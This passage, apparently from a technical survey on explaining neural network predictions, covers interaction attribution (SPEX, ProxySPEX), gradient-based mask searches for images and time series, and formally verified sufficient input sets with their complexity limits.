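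Trying many masks takes more computation on longer inputs. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces information through conversations with AI agents, uses 64 runs over the conversation for each ContextCite attribution, but only one for methods based on attention weights. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the deletion of one sentence at a time, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in, but smaller stand-ins gave less faithful attributions. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate the effects of all single deletions at once. Its mathematical guarantee depends on a stability assumption.

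### When the effects don't add up

The Antarctica example suits a linear model because the effects of the two sentences add up. Lundberg and Lee give an example where they don't. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. The best linear fit with equal weights is 2 + fever + cough, with each symptom counted as 0 or 1:

| Symptoms | True score | Linear fit | Shapley values added up |
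|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The usual measure of fit is *R*², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average score. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for always predicting the average. Over the four combinations of symptoms, *R*² is 0.11 for the linear fit and −0.78 for the Shapley values. The Shapley values fit worse because they must be exact for "neither" and "both", which leaves large errors for a single symptom. They are still the correct Shapley values, but they predict the score poorly for other masks.

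The fit already uses all four masks, so more masks can't help. Adding an interaction term gives 5 · fever + 5 · cough − 8 · fever · cough, which is exact for every combination.

Such combinations are common in language, for example "not bad" and "never fails". Adding a term for every group of words soon becomes impractical, because 100 words form about 79 million groups of up to five.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the groups by assuming that only a few of them matter. They write the score as

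*u*(*m*) = Σ *F*(*T*) · (−1)^(number of visible parts in *T*)

where the sum runs over all groups *T* of parts. Any score has such a *Fourier* form. In the sickness example, *F* is 3 for the empty group, −0.5 for each symptom and −2 for the pair, so the interaction is the largest effect.

SPEX finds the large coefficients with specially designed masks:

1. It chooses sets of masks that mix the coefficients into separate sums. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one of them.
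2. It repeats each set with certain parts switched from visible to hidden and vice versa. Switching one part reverses the sign of a coefficient if that part belongs to the group, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The pattern of signs therefore identifies the group.
3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other sums, which may reveal more of them, and repeats the search.

SPEX switches the parts in combinations taken from an error-correcting code, a technique for sending messages over noisy lines. The number of repetitions then grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts, whereas switching the parts one at a time would take one repetition per part. The search also tolerates some noise in the scores.

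Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering collections, and measured *R*² on 10,000 new random masks per input. SPEX scaled to inputs with about 1,000 parts, while earlier programs for interactions handled around 20. On long inputs, it predicted the model's output up to 20% better than methods that don't model interactions.

They also examined a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In a changed version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the mistake to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that these two words, together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is consistent with the model repeating the answer to the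 original puzzle, although a single example can't establish that.

SPEX needs many runs, about 20,000 for 100 parts and groups of up to five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by a factor of ten by also assuming that when a group has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. This pattern was observed in samples of film reviews and captioned pictures, where more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one part from a top-ranked group were also top-ranked.

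Decision trees are good at finding this kind of structure because they add one part at a time. ProxySPEX runs the model on ordinary random masks, fits a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. Keeping only about 200 coefficients did not worsen the fit. Across four data sets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than the lasso. With more masks, the lasso's accuracy levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept improving, which suggests that the missing interactions, not a shortage of data, limited the lasso. Fitting the trees also takes time, so total time fell by less than the number of runs did, about threefold for a small language model and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model.

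The second assumption can fail. In the XOR classifier, the pair has a large coefficient but neither part has one alone, so a tree doesn't improve by splitting on either part first. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that their trees do poorly when there are a few large interactions without the smaller ones inside them. SPEX doesn't need this assumption, but it can fail when many interactions matter at once.

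Both teams acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than a list of important words. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the human annotations used to check them are plain lists of relevant words, so they can show that SPEX found the right words but not that it combined them correctly.

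## Search by optimising a single mask

RISE and LIME draw their masks at random and never use one mask's score to choose a better one. An experimenter with access to the network itself, not just its outputs, can instead start from one mask and improve it by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks.

A gradient is a list of slopes, here one for each value in the mask. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that value rises slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. Training uses such slopes to adjust the network. In a mask search, the network stays fixed and only the mask changes:

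1. Start with a mask whose values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, since descent needs small steps.
2. Fill the hidden parts, run the network and compute the *objective*, a number that is lower for better masks.
3. Compute the slopes and move every mask value a little in the direction that lowers the objective.
4. Repeat a few hundred times or more.

The starting mask can change the result, because descent follows local slopes. The photograph of two goldfinches scores 0.94 with both birds visible, 0.93 or 0.92 with one hidden, and 0.06 with neither visible. Suppose the search minimises the score plus a penalty of 0.05 for each hidden bird, and partly hidden birds give proportional scores in between. Starting from the full picture, hiding a little of either bird lowers the score at a rate of only 0.01 or 0.02, which is less than the penalty, so the search stays at the full picture. If both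 birds start half hidden, the rates are 0.435 and 0.445 (the Shapley values again), which exceed the penalty, so the search hides both birds completely.

### The objective term by term

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, introduced this search for photographs. Their main version is a deletion search, which minimises

*λ*₁ · Σ (1 − *m_u*) + *λ*₂ · Σ |∇*m_u*|^*β* + average of *f*(shifted *x*, hidden by *m*)

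- The last term contains the score after hiding. The replacement is a blur, which gets stronger as the mask value falls.
- The first term is a penalty on the amount hidden. The mask is a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells, and *λ*₁ is 0.0001. Hiding 100 of the 784 cells therefore costs 0.01, which pays off only if the probability of the class falls by more than that.
- The middle term is a smoothness penalty, in which ∇*m_u* is the difference between a cell and its neighbours. If each pair of unequal neighbours counts once, a hidden block of 10 by 10 cells has 40 such pairs, while 100 scattered cells have 400. With *β* = 3, soft edges are also cheaper than hard ones, because four steps of 1/4 cost only 1/16 as much as one step of 1.
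- The average is over *jitter*, random shifts of up to three pixels between picture and mask. A mask that works only when it lines up exactly with certain pixels does badly on this average.

The program enlarges the coarse mask eightfold and blurs it before use, so the mask can't contain fine detail. The search runs for 300 steps. It starts with the smallest central disc that removes 99% of the score, so the mask already has an effect at the start.

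### Specks that fool the network

If the objective includes only the classifier's score and the amount of input hidden, the search tends to find masks that change the score without hiding any evidence. Neural networks are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that mean nothing to a person but alter the prediction. A mask whose value can be set separately at each pixel can produce such changes.

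Suppose, for example, that greying any one of the 50,176 pixels in a photograph changes the raw score for "goldfinch" by 0.001, up for half the pixels and down for the rest, and that these effects add up. Greying 5,000 random pixels typically changes the score by less than 0.1, because the effects mostly cancel. But greying 5,000 pixels that each lower the score reduces it by 5 points. If the other classes' raw scores stay the same, the probability of "goldfinch" falls from 0.90 to about 0.06. The chosen pixels could be anywhere in the picture, and the bird would still be plainly visible.

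In one real case from Fong and Vedaldi, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, which replaced the hidden parts with a constant colour, it put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole it should have removed. Constant colours and noise cause more trouble than blur because they create strong contrasts.

Preservation has the same weakness. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) show a mask without smoothness constraints that was supposed to keep the evidence for "barn" in a photograph. The pixels it kept formed an artificial barn. Their "hallucination score" measures this effect by counting the edges in the masked picture that the original doesn't have and dividing by the number of edges in the original. On 500 photographs, the score was extremely high for unsmoothed masks and close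 to zero for smooth ones.

The specks do show that the network is sensitive to them. Fong and Vedaldi accept this, but they want to describe how the network behaves on ordinary pictures, where such patterns almost never occur.

### What the first masks found

To check that their masks didn't depend on the blur, Fong and Vedaldi simplified them to on-off shapes and used them to hide parts of 5,000 pictures with blur, noise or a constant colour. The scores dropped quickly with all three. Their masks also produced the smallest boxes that removed 80% to 99% of the score when blurred.

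The most useful results are those we can check by editing the picture. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, not the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that this class's training pictures contain more spoons than jars. In a picture of a truck, a rival method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's score from 0.717 to 0.850.

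The masks did worse at locating objects. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the object. On a set of everyday scenes, the masks hit 37.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the sliding square and 27.9% for always pointing at the centre. Fong and Vedaldi hadn't expected the masks to do well, since a minimal mask needn't cover the object. They also found that the penalties on size and smoothness made the method fail on very small objects.

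### Fixing the area

The two weights are a weakness of the method because score, size and smoothness have no common unit. Nobody can say what *λ*₁ = 0.0001 means, and different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) therefore lets the user fix the visible area as a share *a* of the picture. The search then looks for the highest-scoring mask of that area among masks that are smooth by construction.

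To enforce the area, their method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list that has the right number of zeros followed by ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. For four cells and an area of one half, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). The sorted mask (0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9) has a penalty of 0.18. The mask (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) has the same total but a penalty of 1.04, so the penalty also pushes values towards 0 or 1. The penalty does have a weight, but the program makes it so large that the area comes out almost exactly right, and the weight's precise value hardly matters.

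Repeating the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% gives a plot of score against area. The *extremal* mask is the smallest one that reaches a chosen score, usually the score of the whole picture. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole, and blurring the 20% chosen for deletion lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

Fong and colleagues argue that one extremal mask describes many others, because no smaller mask reaches the same score. That would be true if the search always found the best mask, but gradient descent can't guarantee this. They also report that, below the extremal area, the score rose with area in 98.45% of ImageNet photographs, and conclude that networks usually accumulate evidence steadily. But they used only six areas, which makes the test easy to pass. If the extremal area is 10%, for example,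 only the 5% mask lies below it, so there is no second score to compare.

The new masks scored 88.0% in the pointing game on one photo collection with the network VGG16, compared with 86.9% for RISE. On a harder collection they scored 51.5%, behind Grad-CAM's 54.2%. The same search can also hide *channels*, the separate feature maps inside a network. In one example, 25 of the 528 channels in a layer were enough to keep the original score.

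### Keeping the output stable when the rest is random

An extremal mask only has to work with one replacement, the blur. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, ask which parts keep the output nearly constant when everything else is random. They define the *distortion* of a set *S* of visible parts as

*D*(*S*) = average of ½ · (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*))²

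where *y* agrees with *x* on *S* and has random values elsewhere. The *rate* is the size of the smallest set whose distortion stays below a chosen limit. Both terms come from the theory of lossy compression, where one asks how short a description can be for a given error.

Squaring the difference makes this stricter than comparing average scores. Suppose the original score is 0.90. One set gives 0.80 whatever the filling, and another gives 1.00 for half the fillings and 0.60 for the rest. Both average 0.80, but the first has a distortion of 0.005 and the second 0.025. An increase in the score also counts as distortion, so the porcupine region that scored higher than the whole picture would be penalised here.

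Macdonald and colleagues prove that, even when all *d* inputs are yes-or-no values, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of, say, √*d* of the smallest unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They therefore allow mask values between 0 and 1 and minimise *D* + *λ* · Σ *m_i* by gradient descent. The program passes an approximate mean and variance through the network layer by layer instead of sampling many fillings, and treats the values in each layer as normally distributed.

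They tested the masks on 50 handwritten digits and 50 colour photographs. Starting from a random picture, they restored the original pixels in order of importance and recorded the distortion. On the digits, the distortion fell faster with their method than with seven others, including LIME and SHAP. On the photographs, it fell fastest at first, but other methods did better once more of the picture was visible. The test measures the quantity that their method minimises, so we would expect their method to have some advantage. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the approach to audio and to physical simulations of cities.

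### Masks for time series

A patient's intensive care record may contain dozens of measurements for each of 48 hours, and a mask for it needs a value for every measurement at every hour. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Dynamask, a method that searches for such a mask. It adopts the fixed area, replaces hidden values with an average of the same measurement at nearby times, and can penalise jumps in the mask from one time to the next.

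In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) objects to replacing hidden values with a local average. If a signal has a regular spike every few seconds, averaging flattens the spike and may change the prediction, so an unimportant spike looks important. His method trains a small network along with the mask to produce the replacement, which could be another spike. The objective adds up the size of the mask, the size of the replacement and the change in the prediction. Without the second term, the small network could copy the input, and the mask could hide everything without changing the prediction.

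Both studies used artificial records of three measurements over 200 time steps. Exactly one measurement matters at each step. Precision is the share of marked values that matter, and recall is the share of important values that are marked, both averaged over thresholds. Integrated gradients, one of the rival methods, adds up slopes between a blank input and the real one.

| Method | Precision, 2021 | Recall, 2021 | Precision, 2023 | Recall, 2023 |
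|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Learned replacement | not tested | not tested | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Dynamask's lead in precision disappeared in the second study. Enguehard attributes such differences to problems in the original code. The masks still have the best recall, and the learned replacement has the best balance of precision and recall.

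The hospital data give less support for learning the replacement. Enguehard replaced the 20% of measurements that each method ranked highest and measured how much the predictions of death changed, with a larger change meaning a better ranking. Dynamask scored 0.097 and the learned replacement scored 0.118. But a version of his method that always filled in zero, the average over all patients, scored 0.116, so learning the replacement accounted for very little of the improvement. He suggests that many measurements barely change within one patient, so filling in the patient's own average, as Dynamask does, removes little information.

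The masks gave the most weight to the last hours of the record. A direct check supported this when hiding the last 12 hourly readings changed every prediction of death to survival.

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) favours both kinds of mask because their attributions vary less from one time step to the next and rise as organ failure approaches. The steadiness is weak evidence for Dynamask because it can penalise jumps directly. Newer methods no longer search for a separate mask for each record. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) trains a network to produce the masks, while *CoLaX* (2026) calculates Shapley values for whole segments and fills the gaps with straight lines, which avoids artificial spikes at the segment boundaries.

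### How far the settings decide the answer

The penalties that keep out specks also determine much of how the mask looks. Covert and colleagues call the smoothing, enlarging and jitter in the 2017 method key to its visually compelling results, although they omit these steps from their formal description of the method. A smooth, compact mask is therefore not evidence that the network relies on a smooth, compact region.

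The weights can decide which parts count as important as well. On the artificial records, Enguehard varied the weight on the size of the mask and kept the weight on the replacement at 1:

| Weight on mask size | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

He could see that 1 was a good choice because he knew the right answer, which a doctor with a real patient's record doesn't. Lowering the other weight to 0.1 cut recall from 0.75 to 0.08, as one would expect if the small network had begun to copy its input.

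One response is to fix the mask's area. A threshold such as "keep the original score" also has a clearer meaning than a weight, and fitting masks of several areas shows how the mask grows. Enguehard objects that nobody knows the right area for complicated data and that trying several means fitting several masks. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) describes a small network that takes the area as an input and returns the matching mask. Fong and colleagues say that they removed all tunable settings, but fixing the area still leaves a choice of how smooth the mask should be. For the pointing game, they also had to add up masks of four areas, blur the sum and use smaller areas for the dataset with smaller objects.

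Kolek and colleagues object to smooth masks because they can't separate a fine pattern from whatever lies beside it. Their method, ShearletX, first breaks the picture into *shearlets*, small building blocks that each have a position, a size and a direction. The mask then keeps or removes these blocks instead of pixels. They prove that this can't create new edges in an idealised continuous image, which rules out the artificial barn. In a picture of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp without the child. For the amount of image information it kept, it also retained more of the class probability than smooth masks did, although Kolek and colleagues designed that measure. ShearletX is five times slower and can distort colours that don't matter to the classifier. It also produced slightly more artificial edges than smooth masks did.

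In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) instead restrict the shape even more. Their mask is a single closed outline around a movable centre, described completely by 13 numbers, which are too few to encode scattered specks. They search for an outline that keeps the network's internal description of the picture similar to the original when only the inside is visible, and makes it dissimilar when the inside is blurred. The resulting mask therefore explains that description, not the score of any particular class.

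They compared the outlines with the smooth masks of 2019 on 100 pictures from each of two collections. The table shows the share of the attribution that falls on the object a person marked:

| Pictures and network | Smooth mask | Single outline |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| COCO, DINO | 0.538 | 0.652 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.758 | 0.814 |

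The outline does better in three of the four rows, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all four. Agreement with a person's marking is also weak evidence of what the network uses. On a measure of faithfulness, the smooth mask did better for ResNet-50 (0.091 against 0.050). For DINO, the paper gives conflicting results. The main text has 0.045 for the outline and −0.052 for the smooth mask, while the appendix has −0.033 and 0.010. The outline took 8.6 seconds per picture and the smooth mask 6.1.

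Karimzadeh and colleagues also tested how much the settings matter. In their example, nine starting points led to the same object, with only small differences in the outline. A strong smoothness penalty made the outline nearly circular and a weak one left it irregular, but the location stayed the same. This suggests that a mask's location is more reliable than its shape, at least for pictures with one main object. The method does badly with long, thin objects, even when it uses several outlines.

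The starting point sometimes matters more. *SSplain* (2025), a method for retinal photographs of premature babies, gave sparser and smoother masks after 50 steps starting from the brightness of each pixel than after 400 steps starting with everything visible.

Another approach is to test the mask more strictly and rely less on constraining its shape. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) keeps a smoothness penalty but also requires the prediction to survive random changes to the background. A pattern of specks that preserves the prediction against only one background would fail this requirement, however smooth the mask is.

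## Smallest sufficient sets with a guarantee

A mask that keeps the prediction against a thousand random backgrounds may still fail against the next one. Some methods therefore return a set of parts together with a proof. A *sufficient reason*, or *abductive explanation*, is a set *S* of parts that fixes the class by itself. As long as these parts keep their values, the classifier gives the same class whatever the other parts are:

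*C*(*x* on *S*, *z* elsewhere) = *C*(*x*) for every possible input *z*

Here *C* is the class that the classifier assigns. The score may fall, as long as the same class still has the highest one.

The whole input is always a sufficient reason, so only sufficient reasons that are small, in one of two senses, are informative. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if dropping any part breaks the guarantee. It has *least size* if no other sufficient reason has fewer parts. For example, suppose a classifier with three yes-or-no features outputs 1 if *x*₁ is 1, or if *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the set {*x*₂, *x*₃} is minimal because neither feature is enough alone, but {*x*₁} is a smaller sufficient reason.

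### Dropping one part at a time

Finding a minimal set takes one pass through the parts and a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that the class can't change within a given range of inputs, or to find an input that changes it:

1. Start with all parts fixed.
2. Free the next part and ask the verifier whether the remaining fixed parts still guarantee the class.
3. If they do, leave the part free for good. If they don't, fix it again.
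4. Stop when every part has had its turn.

For the three-feature classifier, the pass runs as follows:

| Part tested | Parts still fixed | Verifier's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | *x*₂, *x*₃ | The output is always 1 | Drop *x*₁ |
| *x*₂ | *x*₃ | (0, 0, 1) gives 0 | Keep *x*₂ |
| *x*₃ | *x*₂ | (0, 1, 0) gives 0 | Keep *x*₃ |

In the opposite order, the program drops *x*₃ and *x*₂ and returns *x*₁ alone. Both results are minimal, so which one the user sees depends on the order. One pass is enough because freeing more parts can only add ways to change the class. A part that the program had to keep early in the pass is therefore still needed at the end.

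*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the grey-square subtraction to each pixel separately, then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, this left 181 pixels fixed on average, compared with 294 for a random order.

Testing every pixel separately and freeing all that pass is unsound, though it would be quicker. In the photograph of two goldfinches, the pixels of either bird can be freed without changing the classification, but not the pixels of both.

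The verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs, which it can do by calculating with ranges. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy network with three inputs. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46. If the second and third inputs stay fixed and the first varies between 0 and 1, a unit inside the network that computes 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃ takes values between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so the network predicts class 2 for every value of the first input between 0 and 1.

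If the calculated ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because they are often wider than the true ones. An exact verifier then splits the problem into cases. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into 0, so the verifier can treat "positive" and "negative" separately, with tighter ranges for each. Every split can double the number of cases, and the verifier often runs out of time. When it does, the program keeps the part in the set, which remains sufficient but may no longer be minimal.

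### Guarantees with exceptions

A set that fixes the class for 99% of fillings may be much smaller than one that fixes it for all. A set *S* is *δ-sufficient* if

P(*C*(*z*) = *C*(*x*), given that *z* agrees with *x* on *S*) ≥ *δ*

where *z* is a random input. If each of the three features above is 0 or 1 with equal probability, fixing *x*₂ alone preserves the output with probability 0.75, so it is enough for *δ* = 0.7.

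Dropping one part at a time is no longer reliable when *δ* is below 1. Suppose a classifier reads two dice and answers "yes" if both show a six or neither does. The input is a double six, and *δ* is 0.7. With both dice fixed, "yes" is certain. With one fixed, the other must also come up six, so the probability is 1/6. With neither fixed, it is 26/36, or about 0.72. The program keeps both dice because dropping either one takes the probability below 0.7, even though the empty set qualifies. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) nevertheless uses such *locally minimal* sets, from which no single part can be dropped, because solving the exact problem is unrealistic for general classifiers.

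*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) collects and extends results on how hard the tasks are. "Hard" means that no fast algorithm handles every case unless P = NP.

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Find a minimal sufficient reason | Fast | Hard |
| Find one of least size | Hard | Harder still |
| Find a minimal *δ*-sufficient set | Hard | Hard |

"Harder still" means that, under standard assumptions, the search would stay hard even if a verifier answered every question instantly. The last row's result for decision trees is surprising because people usually regard them as easy to interpret. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves this result and also finds restricted kinds of tree for which the task is fast.

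In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019; final version 2021) study classifiers built from logical operations on yes-or-no inputs, which neural networks can imitate. They show that, for *δ* from 0.5 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a *δ*-sufficient set of at most *k* parts exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. The difficulty comes from having to choose among the possible sets and count, for each set, the fillings that preserve the predicted class.

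Random sampling largely solves the counting problem if we can tolerate confusing a probability just below *δ* with one just above it. But we still have to choose the set, and Wäldchen and colleagues prove that even with this tolerance, no fast algorithm can come reasonably close to the smallest size unless P = NP. The same was true of the distortion in the previous section.

The problem is easier for the classifier in general than for a single prediction. Bassan, Huang and Katz average the probability in the definition over all inputs *x*. For the dice, this average is 0.60 with neither die fixed, 0.72 with one and 1 with both. Fixing another part never lowers the average, so dropping parts one at a time works again, and it is fast if the random inputs come from a finite data set. But the resulting set describes what the classifier needs on average, so it doesn't explain any one prediction.

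All the hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier. But they rule out a general method that quickly finds the smallest set for every large network. In practice, researchers settle for minimal sets, allow the free parts to change only slightly, or replace the proof with a test on samples.

### Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues, who had introduced LIME, used sampling in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) and a fuller version published in 2018. An *anchor* is a rule, such as "the review contains *not* and *bad*", under which the prediction nearly always stays the same. Its *precision* is how often altered inputs that satisfy the rule still get the original class. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs to which the rule applies.

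The program starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time to the best candidates. It estimates each candidate's precision by running the classifier on randomly altered texts, with more runs where the ranking is unclear. *MAnchors* (2025) states the goal as finding the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold with high probability. The guarantee therefore has two tolerances, one for exceptions to the rule and one for bad luck in the sampling. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that the standard code looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage, and alters texts differently from the method described in 2018.

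The precision also holds only for the alterations the program tries. According to *GANchors* (2019), the original image version tests the classifier on pictures unlike those it was trained on. *GANchors* instead fills the hidden parts with a generative model.

Anchors for different inputs can contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the 2018 experiments on income, reoffending and loans, and found conflicting anchors in every case. These conflicts are compatible with the guarantee, since a precision of 95% allows exceptions. Sufficient reasons in the strict sense can't conflict, because the classifier would have to assign two classes to any input that matched both.

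### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, promise something about the score when everything outside the set is masked. They choose one replacement value and a threshold, and proceed backwards:

1. Hide the part whose loss leaves the score highest, then the next such part, until nothing is visible.
2. Reveal the parts again, starting with the last one hidden, until the score reaches the threshold. These parts form the first *sufficient input subset*.
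3. Hide that subset for good and repeat with the remaining parts, until they can no longer reach the threshold together.

With a threshold of 0.9, the photograph of two goldfinches yields two subsets, one for each bird. A program that stops after the first would report only one bird. Removing any single part of a subset would take the score below the threshold, since step 1 removed the part whose loss lowered the score least, and the score still fell below it. As with the dice, though, a much smaller subset might still reach the threshold.

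The program can check the guarantee exactly, because it involves only one altered input per subset of pixels. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover other ways of filling in the hidden pixels, and the pixels that satisfy it may mean nothing to a person.

### Responsibility

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Explanations for Occluded Images*, rank parts by *responsibility*, a measure from the philosophy of causation. A part's responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other parts one must hide before hiding this part changes the class. In the AND classifier, hiding either part alone changes the output, so each has a responsibility of 1. Each part has a responsibility of 1/2 in the OR classifier, because hiding it changes the output only after the other part is hidden. The Shapley values were 0.5 for both classifiers.

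Calculating responsibility exactly would mean trying every combination of pixels, so the program starts by cutting the picture into a few rectangles. It tries combinations of them, then divides only the rectangles with some responsibility into smaller ones. It repeats this with other random cuts and averages the results. Finally, it reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original class again. The revealed set is sufficient when the other pixels have the chosen fill colour, but it is not guaranteed to be the smallest. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) develops the approach further.

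### How far verification has got

VeriX took 175 seconds per handwritten digit, with sets of 181 pixels, and 854 seconds per traffic sign, with sets of 357 pixels. The guarantees cover only small changes to the pixels outside each set, up to 5% of the brightness range per pixel for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs.

Wu and colleagues also pasted the pixels chosen by Anchors onto other pictures, making 1,000 such changes per original picture. The class stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs. They report 100% for VeriX, but that figure is for the small changes its guarantee covers. The guarantee does not extend to a change as large as a new background.

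Bassan, Elboher and colleagues make a fairer comparison by applying one standard to all methods. They allowed changes of at most 1% for digits and traffic signs and 0.1% for small colour photographs, and found that Anchors gave a sufficient set for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. Sufficient input subsets did so for 22%, 6% and 0%. Neither method guarantees that its sets will pass this test, but someone who takes the word "sufficient" literally would usually be wrong.

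Their own method speeds up verification by merging units that behave alike, which makes the network smaller. It tracks the error this introduces, so a set proved sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the program undoes some of the merging and tries again. On a digit network with seven hidden layers of 200 units, the time fell from 208 to 122 seconds per picture. On traffic signs, it fell from 6.5 hours to 2.8.

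The largest networks appear in De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. These are their averages for handwritten digits:

| Units of the on-off kind | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels in the set | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 20% | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 24,600 | 25% | 255 | 10 minutes |
| 230,000 | 25% | 457 | 74 minutes |

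The last row averages only three pictures, and its sets contain more than half of all pixels. The usual procedure did worse on this network, taking four hours per picture and returning 452 pixels. It did not show that any of them was needed, because the verifier could not find an input that changed the class.

De Palma and colleagues therefore also let the undecided pixels vary in later checks, which makes it easier to find such an input. They found one for 207 of the 457 pixels. This evidence is limited because the change of class may depend on undecided pixels that the final set holds fixed.

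A faster approach frees many pixels at once. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class. It then frees the pixels with the lowest limits, as long as their total stays within the original class's lead. Adding up these worst cases makes this safe even for pixels that matter only together. On a traffic-sign network, FAME returned 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), returned 338 in 185 seconds. On another of the four networks tested, FAME's sets were larger, with 333 pixels compared with 313 for VeriX+. Boumazouza and colleagues also applied the method to a small residual network, a design related to ResNet-50.

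Computing guaranteed sufficient sets for an ordinary photo classifier is still far from practical. Testing the 50,176 pixels of one photograph separately would take 35 days at a minute per pixel, and the verifier would probably fail on most of them. Another option is to build networks that are easier to verify. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses networks that process each feature separately and add up the results, so the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

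### Inputs that never occur

The most common criticism of sufficient reasons is that the guarantee must hold for every possible value of the other features, including inputs that nobody will ever see, which makes the sets too large to be useful. To prove that a goldfinch's head is sufficient, the verifier would have to show that no pattern of adversarial specks on the rest of the picture changes the classification. An ordinary network would be unlikely to pass this test unless nearly all the pixels were fixed.

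But some of the extra pixels are real evidence. VeriX's set for a handwritten 2 includes black background pixels, because making them white could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. A person asked to explain the 2 would probably mention only the white strokes.

The usual remedy is to allow only small changes, but the set then depends on how much change is allowed. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues report that no pixel needs to be fixed if each may change by 1%, but nearly all must be fixed if each may change by 100%. Small changes also hide almost nothing, since a dark pixel made 5% brighter is still dark, so a pixel outside the set may carry information the network needs. The allowed changes still include adversarial patterns, so the guarantee is not limited to realistic inputs.

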